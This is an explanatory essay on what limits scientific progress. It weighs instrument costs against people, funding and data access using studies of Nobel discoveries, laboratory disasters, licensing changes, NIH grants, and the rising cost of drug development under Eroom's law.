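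That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the category includes statistics and mathematics. Statistical methods alone appear in 62% of the discoveries. The Nash equilibrium, a mathematical concept from game theory, also qualifies, although its discovery involved no observation or experiment. The category is so broad that it's hard to think of a discovery that would count against the thesis. The result also provides little evidence about cost, since mathematics needs little equipment.

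The timing of discoveries is better evidence. Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026) finds that discoverers reported a stroke of luck in about one in six major discoveries, and that these usually came soon after the first use of a new tool. For instance, an improved microscope revealed cells, and a new spectrograph revealed the first planet outside the solar system. Krauss's *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (2025) traces each of more than 350 scientific fields to a new method or tool. About a quarter of these fields, such as laser physics, are the study of a tool. But all these studies start from successes, so measuring how often a new tool leads to a major discovery would also require a list of the tools that led to none.

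The psychologist Anthony Greenwald (2012), in *There is Nothing so Theoretical as a Good Method*, sorted the Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1991 to 2011 into awards for method and awards for theory. He counted 63 for method (82%) and 14 for theory. The share for method was lowest in physics (71%) and highest in medicine (91%). But "method" covers almost anything that isn't theory, including the discovery that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which by Greenwald's account relied on existing technology. He judged that 29% of the method awards used existing methods, so new methods still account for about 58% of all the awards.

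In astronomy, large instruments seem to matter more than they used to. *Big and Small* (2010) plots the scale of the instrument or team behind ten Nobel-winning discoveries, and that scale rises over time. The sample is small and the author judged scale subjectively, but one pair of cases fits Rescher's view very well. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson shared a prize for detecting, in 1965, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The next prize for work on this radiation went to the leaders of the COBE satellite project, which measured it far more precisely and involved more than 1,000 people.

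### Many tools began as cheap ideas

The discovery of DNA's double helix in 1953 shows how hard it is to separate tools from ideas. Dyson considers it a prime example of a revolution driven by a tool, because it depended on X-ray diffraction. Krauss lists it among the great discoveries made without an experiment, because it came from interpreting images that Rosalind Franklin had already produced. Both descriptions are fair. Linus Pauling, who hadn't seen the best images, wrongly proposed a structure with three strands. Franklin had made those images but hadn't yet worked out the full structure when James Watson and Francis Crick did.

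Other discoveries came from reasoning with little or no new data. Einstein's 1905 law of the photoelectric effect explained measurements that others had published, and Roger Penrose's work on black holes in 1965 was a mathematical proof. In 1972 Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa explained an asymmetry in particle physics by predicting at least three families of quarks. Their hypothesis cost next to nothing, but physicists needed almost three decades and some very large, very expensive machines to confirm it fully.

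Rescher's idea of saturation also has exceptions. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov won the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, which they had peeled from graphite with ordinary adhesive tape. Laboratories had owned tape and graphite for decades. Geim and Novoselov needed good microscopes to recognise the graphene, but nobody had to build a new, more expensive generation of equipment first.

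The strongest evidence against a simple link between tools and cost comes from Krauss's own *Discovery tools* (2026), in which Krauss looked at the ten tools and methods that later Nobel-winning discoveries used most. Six of the ten cost less than $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices, and the other four cost less than $10,000. The table gives some examples.

| Tool | Year | What it does | Cost of the first version, in 2025 dollars |
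|---|---|---|---|
| Particle accelerator | 1929 | Speeds up charged particles | 467 |
| Electron microscope | 1933 | Magnifies with electrons instead of light | about 2,800 |
| NMR spectrometer | 1946 | Probes atomic nuclei with magnetic fields | 7,379 |
| Maser | 1954 | Produces concentrated microwaves; led to the laser | 5,944 |
| PCR | 1985 | Copies small samples of DNA millions of times | a few hundred at most |

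These sums are mostly for parts. They don't seem to include the inventors' salaries, the laboratories they worked in or other people's failed attempts. They are also the costs of prototypes, and later versions can cost far more. Ernest Lawrence's next accelerators cost about 100 times as much as his first. Nine of the ten tools date from 1954 or earlier, so the list may reflect a time when instruments cost less. Krauss's main recent example, LIGO, cost more than $1 billion. In 2015 its two detectors registered gravitational waves for the first time, by measuring shifts of a ten-thousandth of a proton's width.

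Even so, the list suggests how Krauss and Rescher could both be right. Rescher describes what happens when scientists keep pushing one kind of instrument further, while Krauss describes the arrival of new kinds, which start out crude and cheap and improve quickly. The overall cost of science then depends on how often somebody thinks of a new kind of instrument, which takes ideas at least as much as money.

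### The instrument and the measurement

Many frontier instruments have become far more expensive. The largest particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva, cost several billion dollars even though it reused an existing tunnel. CERN's proposed successor, the Future Circular Collider, would need a new tunnel about 91 km long. In its 2025 feasibility study, CERN estimated the cost of the first stage at about 15 billion Swiss francs and expected its member states to decide on the project around 2028. In astronomy, the Rockefeller Foundation granted $6 million in 1928, or somewhat over $100 million in today's money, for the 200-inch telescope on Palomar Mountain, while the James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion. The newest lithography machines, which print the patterns on computer chips, sell for around €350 million each, about twice the price of the previous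 generation.

The cost of accelerators has risen more slowly than the energy they give each particle. Lawrence's first successful accelerators gave each particle about 80,000 electronvolts, and the LHC gives each proton 6.8 trillion, which is 85 million times as much. The cost rose by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20 million. As Rescher's argument predicts, energy became cheaper, but physicists needed so much more of it that the total cost still soared.

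Rescher's assumption that each level of equipment would yield its share of major findings may be too optimistic for particle physics. In 2012 the LHC found the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in the 1960s, but it has found none of the other new elementary particles that many physicists had hoped for. The first stage of the new collider would run at lower energies than the LHC and aim for precision instead.

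In some fields, the price of a single measurement has fallen sharply. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, a nearly 200,000-fold drop. The cost began falling fastest around 2008, when sequencing centres switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. A top machine still costs about $1 million, but it spreads that cost over thousands of genomes. Similarly, chip factories have become more expensive with each generation, while the price of a calculation has fallen.

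The fall in the price of genome sequencing made a new kind of research possible without any need to explore more extreme conditions. Geneticists who look for the causes of common diseases have to compare very large numbers of people. UK Biobank, a British health study, has sequenced the genomes of about half a million volunteers, which would have cost more than $45 trillion at the 2001 price. Rescher thought repetition had little value in research, so he might have dismissed cheap sequencing as a research tool that would end up in the classroom, as the electroscope did. Repetition does add little for some questions. Physicists need to measure the mass of the Higgs boson precisely, and a thousand cheap, imprecise machines wouldn't help them.

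Cheap computing may have had a similar effect on methods in general. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, used a machine-learning classifier to sort more than 3 million articles and found that the share mainly presenting a new method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. Among the most cited 1% of papers, the share grew by 0.11 percentage points a year before 1988 and by 3.42 points a year between 1988 and 1991. They link the surge to affordable personal computers, and later to free software, but show only that these changes happened at about the same time. A paper about a new method also isn't necessarily important. But if they are right, researchers developed more methods when tools became cheaper.

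### Where the research money goes

Large equipment takes up a small share of university research budgets in the United States, which suggests that costly instruments are not the main burden on research. According to surveys by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), universities in the early 2020s spent only about 3% of their research money on equipment large enough to count as a capital purchase. They spent a little over 40% on salaries and benefits, and about a quarter on overheads such as buildings and administration. Equipment's share had fallen from about 7% in the mid-1980s, whereas rising instrument costs would be expected to increase it. Companies also spend more than half of their research money on staff.

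Over the long run, the price of biomedical research has risen faster than prices in general, according to an index the US government calculates for the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research. Salaries carry the most weight in that index. Research gets more expensive partly because it employs skilled people, whose pay tends to rise with the rest of the economy. Bloom and colleagues remove this effect by dividing spending by a wage.

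Even if instruments had been free, universities would have saved only 3% of their research money, so the price of the equipment they buy can't explain why research effort has grown many times over.

The figure leaves out a lot of equipment, though. Governments pay for colliders and space telescopes through other budgets, and a university whose astronomers use one may pay nothing for the observing time. Smaller instruments count as supplies, and fees paid to a sequencing centre count as services. Pay for the people who build and run the machines counts as salaries. Most of the 1,000 people behind COBE were there because of the instrument, but an accountant would record their pay under staff costs. Rescher's thesis concerns the whole cost of making an observation, which no single line in these surveys measures.

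Equipment can matter a lot even if it takes up a small share of a laboratory's budget. If equipment and people can replace each other fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of one) and laboratories divide their money sensibly, doubling an input with a 3% share raises output by about 2%. If equipment and people can hardly replace each other, a laboratory that loses half its equipment may lose half its output, however little the equipment cost. The budget looks the same in both cases, so one has to look at laboratories that actually lost their equipment to tell which case applies.

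## What happens when research gains or loses money, equipment or people?

Long-run trends can't show which input limits research, because too many things change at once. While research effort on computer chips grew 18-fold, the industry hired more people, bought more expensive machines and moved on to harder problems. Natural experiments provide better evidence, because an event outside scientists' control, such as a fire or a change in patent licences, alters one input for some scientists but not for others.

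Suppose a laboratory published 4 papers a year before a fire and 3.5 a year afterwards, while a similar laboratory elsewhere went from 4 to 4.2. Without the fire, the first laboratory would probably have grown to 4.2 as well, so 0.7 papers a year is a better estimate of its loss than the 0.5 by which its output fell. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two laboratories' output would have followed the same trend without the fire, so researchers check that it did in the years before.

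Few of these studies, even the clean experiments, record what the lost input cost, so it is hard to tell whether that input was limiting progress. Most also follow individual scientists or departments, so they may not show whether a rival made the discovery that a laboratory destroyed by fire missed.

### Scientists and buildings in wartime Germany

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and later from Austrian ones. About a decade later, Allied bombing destroyed some university buildings but not others. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to compare the value of people and facilities in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Staff losses varied widely between departments: Göttingen's mathematics department lost more than half its staff, while many departments lost nobody. Bomb damage also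 varied, because bomber crews could aim at a city but rarely at a particular laboratory.

Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much output typically varies. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations. Bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but departments that lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost half a century after the first dismissals. One reason is that eminent scientists attract other good ones, so departments that lost them later made weaker appointments.

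These figures alone don't show that people are the main limit on research, because a tenth of a department's staff may cost much more than a tenth of its buildings. If the staff cost four times as much, the immediate loss per mark of spending would have been the same for both. Cost less easily explains the difference in how long the damage lasted.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the collaborators of 112 eminent American life scientists who died while still active. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss depended more on how close their topics were to the dead scientist's than on whether they had worked in the same place. If they had mainly lost access to a laboratory, we would expect location to matter more. This is some of the best evidence that good hypotheses, or the judgment to choose among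 them, can be scarce.

### Laboratories hit by fires and floods

Waldinger's results suggest that equipment is easy to replace. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied more recent disasters and reached a different conclusion. They searched news archives, incident reports and the diary of the Animal Liberation Front for fires, storms, floods, malfunctions and attacks that damaged laboratories between 1980 and 2012. They excluded events in which scientists were killed or injured, and accidents that seemed to result from scientists' carelessness. That left 102 events and 244 heads of laboratories, mostly in the natural sciences and medicine. They paired each laboratory head with a scientist elsewhere who had a similar field, career and publication record.

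After the disaster, the affected scientists published 16% fewer papers than their counterparts, or about 0.6 fewer a year. When Baruffaldi and Gaessler weighted papers by the standing of the journal, the fall was 18%. The decline showed no sign of fading after 15 to 20 years. The number of papers in the top 5% by citations fell by about 28%, compared with about 14% for those in the bottom half.

The table converts their estimates for different groups into percentages.

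| Laboratory heads | Change in output, weighted by journal |
|---|---|
| Undamaged, in the same department | No clear change |
| Damage below $100,000 | No clear change |
| Damage of $100,000 to $1 million | −20% |
| Damage of $1 million to $10 million | −26% |
| Damage above $10 million | −21% |
| Lost only things that suppliers sell | No clear change |
| Lost things they had made themselves | −24% |

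Colleagues who suffered no damage showed no clear change, so it is unlikely that the matching produced the result or that a disaster harms a whole department through disruption alone. Above $100,000, the size of the loss made little difference. Whether suppliers could replace what was lost mattered much more.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler call what scientists make for their own research "specialized" capital, including home-built instruments, collections of specimens and animals bred over many generations. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 did about $4 million of damage, but for one scientist the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that "had taken 14 years to develop". Another laboratory lost six one-of-a-kind machines that its staff had built over six years. By contrast, a facility that lost its DNA sequencers sent samples to an outside company until the insurance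 paid for new ones.

Among scientists who lost only standard equipment, those in the oldest third of laboratories went on to produce about 60% more than their counterparts, apparently because insurance paid for modern replacements. This estimate comes from a small group and is very uncertain, but it suggests that outdated equipment had been limiting their work.

Losing specialized materials also freed some scientists from old topics. A collection built up over decades can keep a scientist on a topic after better topics have appeared. After the loss, these scientists' papers used more keywords that were new to them. One botanist who started a new line of research at 59 called it "vastly rewarding". Among scientists who lost specialized materials, output fell by about a third in newer laboratories but by only about 16% in older ones, where scientists were also more likely to change direction.

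The fall in output could have had other causes. Affected scientists were more likely to stop publishing or move to a lower-ranked institution, but output still fell when Baruffaldi and Gaessler excluded those who did. The number of papers with the laboratory head as last author, the usual position for whoever provided the laboratory, fell by 18%, while the number with the head as first author did not fall. Baruffaldi and Gaessler take this as a sign that lost equipment, rather than stress or lost motivation, was responsible. But the number with the head in the middle of the author list fell just as much, which is harder to explain by lost equipment unless collaborators had wanted the lost materials.

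The distinction between specialized and standard equipment is less certain than the overall result. Much of the information came from a survey of scientists, sometimes decades after the event, and those whose work never recovered may be more likely to call their losses irreplaceable. Older laboratories also tend to have more senior heads with better connections, so the age of their equipment may not be why they recovered.

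An effect this large is still hard to reconcile with equipment's small share of research budgets. With an elasticity of substitution of one, equipment would have to make up about 25% of a laboratory's costs, rather than 3%, for losing half of it to cut output by 16%. So either other inputs replace equipment poorly, or its true share of costs is much larger than the accounts show. Probably both are true. The Santa Cruz strains, for example, would have appeared in the university's accounts mainly as 14 years of salaries.

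### Why the two studies disagree

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Waldinger measured damage to buildings, and a department that had moved its instruments to the countryside could lose its building and keep most of its equipment. Much of the equipment that did burn was probably standard and could be bought again, whereas a modern biologist's mutant flies or engineered mice often exist in only one place.

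Waldinger also followed departments rather than individuals. A department can recover by hiring someone whose specimens are safe in another city, even if the scientist who lost everything never recovers. In a preliminary analysis, Baruffaldi and Gaessler found only temporary effects on the output of the other members of the damaged laboratories. The lasting loss may therefore fall mainly on the person who spent years building the collection, and the loss to science as a whole may be well below 16%.

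Bombing may look less harmful in Waldinger's study than it would have in normal times. He compared bombed departments with German departments whose buildings were intact, but after 1945 those departments also had little money, few supplies and a divided country to deal with. Reconstruction then gave the bombed departments newer facilities, much as insurance did for the oldest laboratories in the later study.

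An earlier fire, in 1989, killed several hundred thousand animals at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, one of the world's main suppliers of research mice. Baruffaldi et al. (2020), in *Fire & mice*, found that the shortage harmed scientists most if they had no other mice to use. Affected scientists also moved to topics new to them.

### Cheaper mice and satellite images

We can see how inputs affect research by studying disasters that take them away from scientists and changes in licensing and prices that make them available. The licensing and price changes can also show who had been shut out.

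In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of engineered mice. Cre-lox mice let researchers switch a gene on or off in a chosen tissue, and Onco mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics needed costly licences to use the mice and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated agreements that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

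*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared these mice with others that the agreements did not cover, mainly "knock-out" mice, in which scientists have disabled a gene. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite the article that first described it, so citations roughly show how much research relies on each mouse. Aghion reported in a lecture at the Collège de France (*Économie de la science*, 2016) that citations to the newly accessible mice rose by 30% relative to the others, and by 43% in the longer run.

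Scientists new to the mice did most of the additional work. The number of citing papers from senior authors who had never cited a given mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among previous users was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The use of new keywords in citing papers rose by 26%, but the use of old ones did not rise. Laboratories that already had the mice mostly continued their existing work, while others tried the mice on different problems. Murray and colleagues found no sign that weaker patent control discouraged scientists from creating new mice.

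The numbers are less precise than they look, because the agreements covered only 130 of the 2,171 mice in the study, including 28 Cre-lox mice. Some newcomers may also have switched from other research animals, in which case total research grew by less than 30%. The change in topics is more convincing evidence that the licences had kept researchers from testing some hypotheses.

Landsat, the American satellite programme that has photographed the Earth's surface since 1972, provides a larger example. In 1985 the government handed it to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and did not let customers share them. When the programme returned to the government in 1995, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share images for free. A typical study looked at three areas, so comparing each area at two dates took six images. These cost $26,400 under the private operator and $15,000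 afterwards, or nothing if a colleague already had them.

In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) matched about 24,000 papers that used or mentioned Landsat to the places they studied. The number of papers had stopped growing under the private operator and began growing again soon after 1995. To rule out other causes, the researchers divided the Earth into blocks about 115 miles across. Clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with few good images by 1985, so cheaper access should have mattered less there. Papers about the well-photographed blocks roughly tripled relative to papers about the others, and highly cited papers rose sixfold.

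The sixfold figure is based on small numbers, since the average was only about one highly cited paper a year for every 500 blocks. But the number of Landsat papers grew faster than the number of other papers in earth and environmental science, so a general rise in interest in the environment can't explain the increase. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited most. New users often studied neglected regions close to home and brought in new topics.

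A 43% price cut alone seems unlikely to triple research, so the right to share was probably more important. In this case, the expensive instrument already existed and had already taken the pictures. An additional user cost almost nothing, but the price kept out people who had worthwhile questions. This is a different problem from the one Rescher described, and a much cheaper one to solve. (Google DeepMind's free release of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold is a later example of the same kind.)

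### One grant and a whole budget

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, found that a standard NIH grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. This effect is smaller than one might expect, since money pays for all the other inputs. Using applications from 1980 to 2000, they compared scientists who scored just above and just below the NIH's funding cutoff. These scientists should be about equally good, so any later difference between them should come mainly from the grant.

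But the scientists below the cutoff kept working, and Jacob and Lefgren suggest that many found money elsewhere. If a scientist misses a $1.7 million grant but raises $1.2 million from a charity and a later application, the comparison measures the effect of an extra $500,000, although it appears to measure the effect of $1.7 million. It also leaves out whoever would otherwise have received the charity's money. Postdoctoral fellowships raised publications by about 20%, perhaps because early-career scientists have fewer other sources of money.

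Money had a much larger effect when scientists had no alternative. After the Soviet Union collapsed, research funding there nearly disappeared, and the financier George Soros paid for emergency grants to more than 28,000 scientists. Each grant was worth about $500, a tiny fraction of an NIH award. In *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), Ganguli compared applicants on either side of the cutoff and found that a grant more than doubled publications and made scientists more likely to stay in research. Since such small grants had such large effects, lack of money was plainly the main limit on these scientists' work.

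Measuring the effect of total funding requires comparing whole research areas, so that money moving between laboratories within an area cancels out. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019) did this in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* by using a quirk in how the NIH chooses projects. Committees of scientists each score applications on a particular kind of science, but separate institutes, each responsible for certain diseases, fund them. The NIH adjusts the scores to make committees comparable, so two applications of similar quality can fall on opposite sides of an institute's funding cutoff. Some combinations of disease and science therefore get more money than others for reasons that have little to do with their promise.

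An extra $10 million for a research area led to a net increase of 2.7 patents by drug and biotechnology companies. About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. A study that followed only grant winners, or only the intended disease, would have missed much of this benefit. Patents are an imperfect measure of advances here too, and the estimate doesn't show whether the money worked by paying for people, equipment or tests.

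Patenting can even rise when research funding falls. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina and colleagues examined sudden cuts in federal funding for narrow fields at 22 American universities. Affected researchers published less and started fewer high-technology companies, but they patented more. The lost papers tended to be good basic research, and the additional patents were cited less than usual. Private money had replaced part of the federal money, as Jacob and Lefgren's explanation would predict, but it paid for a different kind of work.

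In 2025, the US government proposed cutting the NIH budget by about 40%. In *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025), Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat used old application scores to identify the past grants that a cut of that size would probably have eliminated. Of 557 drugs approved since 2000, more than half had a patent that cited research from at least one of those grants. Some of the drugs might have been developed anyway, since a citation may be incidental and other funders might have stepped in. But these grants had the weakest scores, so the result is evidence against the idea that a funder could drop its lowest-ranked projects and lose little.

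### Why more papers may not mean faster progress

More money may produce more papers without making a field's central ideas change any faster. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Chu and Evans examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects and the 1.8 billion citations between them. They found that as a field publishes more papers each year, citations concentrate on works that are already highly cited. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The list of most cited papers also changed less from year to year.

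Chu and Evans blame limited attention. In a field of 1,000 papers a year, a scientist can look at most of the new work, and a good paper can gain readers gradually. Nobody can keep up with 100,000 papers a year, so readers and reviewers rely on well-known works, and authors have a reason to present their own work as an addition to them. In a field that large, extra money for laboratories may produce tested results that few people notice. Progress would be limited by the time of people who can recognise a good result.

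This evidence is weaker than a natural experiment, because large fields differ from small ones in other ways. Researchers in a mature field may keep citing the same papers because those papers are right, and an accepted method can support rapid progress for decades. Researchers also cite papers partly out of habit, so a stable list of most-cited papers need not mean that the science has stalled.

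Some experimental evidence supports the idea that established work can crowd out alternatives. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied life-science fields after a leading figure died unexpectedly. The dead scientist's collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. These outsiders already had hypotheses and the means to test them, so a lack of laboratories or grants had apparently not kept them away.

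A scientist's death can deprive close colleagues of a source of ideas and also make room for people with different ones. The deaths that set back collaborators in the earlier finding may therefore harm the field less, or even help it.

### Which input is scarce depends on the field

In the 1980s and 1990s, access was the main limit on research that used existing data, such as satellite images. There were already plenty of questions and people to study them, and the work could go ahead once prices fell and permissions loosened. Laboratories working with engineered mice faced a similar barrier, although once they had the mice they still needed staff, animal facilities and experiments.

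Much experimental biology also depends on strains, specimens and instruments that took years to make. Evidence from damaged laboratories suggests that these limit what a scientist can do, but a larger equipment budget would not quickly provide more of them. Baruffaldi and Gaessler recommend longer grants and more sharing of materials. Sharing also protects against loss, since a mouse strain kept in two places can survive a fire in one.

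In physics, chemistry and mathematics, the German evidence suggests that people matter more than buildings. But it is old and of little use for fields that depend on one enormous machine. Particle physics has too few colliders for anyone to compare laboratories that lost one with those that did not, so Rescher's thesis remains largely untested where it is most plausible.

In medicine, total public funding clearly affects how much companies invent. But a patent on a molecule comes long before an approved drug, and none of these natural experiments changed the cost of testing a drug in patients.

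## Why do new drugs cost so much, and is AI changing that?

Drug companies report what they spend on research and regulators record what they approve, so medicine has one of the longest records of what an advance costs. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) divided the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. The number of drugs per billion dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950, a hundredfold fall by 2010. They called this Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards, because computer chips had steadily improved instead. Bloom and colleagues found a smaller fall, of about five times, partly because they started in 1970 and divided spending by wages, which rose faster than prices.

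Laboratory tools improved greatly over the same period. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite estimates that a chemist's yearly output of new molecules rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. If companies had mainly been short of molecules or quick ways to screen them, drugs should have become cheaper.

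### Explanations for Eroom's law

Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues proposed four causes, including the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if every new song had to be better than the Beatles' and the old records cost almost nothing. New drugs face similar competition because old drugs work as well as ever and become cheap when their patents expire. In *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell considers this arguably the most important cause. Cheap generic drugs now fill more than 90% of American prescriptions, so companies have moved to diseases for which earlier research failed to find treatments. Proposing treatments for those diseases is still easy, but few work.

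They also blamed cautious regulators, who tighten the rules after each scandal and seldom loosen them, and companies that spent too freely on research because being first to market was so profitable. Finally, they blamed a bias towards brute force. Companies had replaced older work on animals and patients with screening huge numbers of molecules against single proteins, and had expected too much from the screening.

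The decline stopped around 2010. The FDA had approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year for decades, and the number has roughly doubled since around 2010. Scannell calls the improvement modest compared with the earlier fall and notes that the newer drugs each treat fewer patients, partly because more of them are for rare diseases.

Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reports that the largest companies spent $1.19 billion for each drug that reached late-stage development in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. Consumer prices rose by roughly half over that time, so inflation explains only part of the increase. Companies don't seem to lack drug candidates. The data firm Citeline counted 5,995 drugs in development in 2001 and 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*. The count fell by 3.9% the next year, partly because Citeline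 changed how it collects data.

### What one drug costs

Estimates of the cost of a new drug range from a few hundred million dollars to almost three billion, mainly because they measure different things. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) based its estimates on the contracts that companies sign for clinical trials. A typical late-stage trial has about 630 patients at $53,000 each, so it costs about $34 million, and most drugs need two or three. The total for a drug that succeeds at every stage was $173 million. It rose to $516 million when the study included the cost of failed drugs, and to $879 million when it also included the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited.

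Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, instead used company accounts to compare companies' research spending with the total months patients spent in their trials. They estimated that each additional patient-month was associated with about $6,500 more spending. They then used the patient-months behind 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019 to estimate what each drug cost to develop. Including failures and the cost of capital, the median was $708 million and the average was $1.31 billion. Two unusually expensive drugs account for about a quarter of that average, so the median is a better guide to the cost of a typical drug.

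The best-known high estimate, $2.8 billion, comes from DiMasi and colleagues. They used confidential company figures that outsiders can't check and that cover only drugs the companies invented themselves. Deloitte's figure is also high, but it covers only very large companies.

Clinical trials make up about half the cost of developing a new drug, or slightly more. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) found a range of 50% to 58% in the few studies that give a breakdown, and Sertkaya and colleagues put the share at 53% with the cost of capital and 60% without. Most of the rest is laboratory and animal work, the stage that AI has changed most. The cost of this stage is the least certain because nobody has good data on it. Sertkaya and colleagues assumed that its ratio to trial costs was the same as in DiMasi's study.

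### Cheaper discovery or fewer failures?

The average cost of an approved drug is the average cost of a candidate divided by its chance of approval. The table shows this calculation, using figures from Sertkaya and colleagues. Phase 1 trials check safety and dose in a few dozen people, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in a few hundred, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or another treatment in larger groups.

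| Stage | Cost for one candidate | Chance of passing | Chance of approval from the start of this stage | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | $11.8 million | 68% | 8.5% | $139 million |
| Phase 1 | $7.1 million | 60% | 12.5% | $57 million |
| Phase 2 | $21.0 million | 36% | 21% | $101 million |
| Phase 3 | $89.3 million | 66% | 58% | $154 million |

The last column adds up to $451 million. FDA review and post-approval trials bring the total to $516 million. The average candidate costs only $38 million before it fails or finishes phase 3, because most candidates fail before the expensive trials. But only 8.5% win approval, so a company needs about 12 candidates for each new drug.

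The next table changes one number at a time and leaves out the cost of capital.

| Change | Cost per approved drug | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $516 million | |
| Phase 1 success rises from 60% to 75% | $477 million | 7% |
| Laboratory and animal work costs half as much | $446 million | 13% |
| Phase 3 success rises from 66% to 80% | $434 million | 16% |
| Phase 2 success doubles, from 36% to 72% | $367 million | 29% |

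Doubling the success rate in phase 2 saves more than twice as much as halving the cost of laboratory work. With twice the success rate, a company has to start only half as many candidates per approved drug, which halves what it spends on laboratory work and on phases 1 and 2. Phase 3 spending per approved drug stays the same, because the same number of candidates get that far.

Laboratory work matters more when the cost of capital is counted, because companies pay for it years before they earn anything. Halving the cost of that work then saves 20%, but doubling the phase 2 success rate still saves more.

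### Why a better test can beat a bigger search

Almost two thirds of the drugs that enter phase 2 fail there, although they passed every earlier test in cells, animals and healthy people. Those tests evidently don't predict very well what a drug will do for patients. Scannell and Bosley call how well a test predicts this its predictive validity. They measure it as the correlation between candidates' scores on an early test and their results on the test that matters, such as a trial in patients. A correlation of 1 means the early test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance.

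They modelled drug discovery as a search in which a company tests many candidates and keeps those with the highest scores. The table gives the model's estimate of the share of chosen candidates that would work in patients, assuming that 1% of all candidates would.

| Correlation with results in patients | Keep the top 1 in 1,000 | Keep the top 1 in 10,000 | Keep the top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
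| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |

When a test is very poor, with a correlation of only 0.1 between its results and a drug's effect on patients, screening a hundred times as many candidates raises the hit rate only from 2.3% to 3.0%. Improving the correlation to 0.2 doubles the hit rate. With a better test, at 0.4, a gain of 0.1 raises the hit rate slightly more than a tenfold increase in screening does, but less than a hundredfold increase. A larger search finds candidates that score extremely well on the test, but if the test mostly measures something other than the effect on patients, the high scores mostly reflect that other thing.

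Scannell and Bosley think that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as noise. Managers can easily count how many molecules a machine screens in a day but can only guess how predictive the results are, so they tend to spend money on faster screening.

This may explain how drugs became more expensive while tools became cheaper. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors often tried new compounds directly on patients, with few of today's protections. They could try only a few compounds, but they saw how each one affected patients. Researchers also had good animal tests for some diseases, including bacterial infections and high blood pressure. Those tests led to good drugs, which became cheap generics, so companies no longer had a reason to keep using the tests. Researchers have only poor tests for the diseases that remain, such as Alzheimer's and many advanced cancers. *Rewiring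 Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, a review of the field, describes stroke as an extreme case, in which large investments in animal research have produced no evidence that the results carry over to patients.

Nobody has measured whether predictive validity fell. To do that, researchers would have to give patients many drugs, including ones that had failed the early tests. Scannell and Bosley admit that any estimate will be an educated guess, and the correlations in the table are only illustrations. But their explanation fits the recovery since 2010. Genetics has helped researchers identify patients whose disease has a single known cause, for whom they can build tests that predict well. Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval if human genetics supported the link between their target and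 the disease.

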